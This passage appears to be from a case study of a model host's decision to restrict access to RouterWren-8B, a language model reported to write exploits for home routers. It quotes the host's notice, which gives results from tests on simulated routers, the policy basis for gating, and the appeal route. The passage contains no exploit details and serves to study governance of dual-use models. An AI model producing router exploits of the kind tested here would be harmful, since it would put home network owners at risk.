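The two results are too close for guesses like these to separate. At a 40% chance of danger, removal would come out ahead. She chooses gating because security testers have a real use for the model and the host can still remove it later. The main risk is that an approved user leaks it. On 14 May, the host sends the uploader this decision:

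> **Access to RouterWren-8B**
>
> From today until 12 August, people worldwide will need our approval to download this model or its two compressed copies. This replaces the quarantine of 1 May. Security testers and researchers can apply for access, and we aim to answer within three working days.
>
> We received a complaint that the model writes working exploits for home routers. We tested it and its probable parent on five isolated, simulated routers. It succeeded in 14 of 50 attempts, and the parent in one. Nine of the model's successes used flaws that your training articles explain. The other five suggest that it may have learnt to exploit flaws beyond those articles, but our test was too small to be sure. The model did not do clearly better than its parent on a knowledge quiz.
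>
> Section 6 of our terms lets us restrict models that substantially increase what attackers can already do. We think there is a serious chance that this model does. We have not found that you designed it for break-ins.
>
> Software scored the tests, and a member of staff checked the results and made the decision.
>
> We have asked a government institute to test the model. We will lift the restriction if we receive good evidence that the model adds little to what attackers can already do, and we may remove the model if someone uses it in an attack. We will review the decision by 12 August even if the institute has not replied.
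>
> You can appeal free of charge until 14 November by replying to this message. A colleague who was not involved in the decision will consider your appeal. You can also go to court.

The host sends a similar statement to the owner of the compressed copies, and tells the complainant the outcome and how to challenge it. The host publicly states only that it has restricted the model under section 6. It keeps the files, the settings and the test records so the colleague who hears an appeal can repeat the tests.
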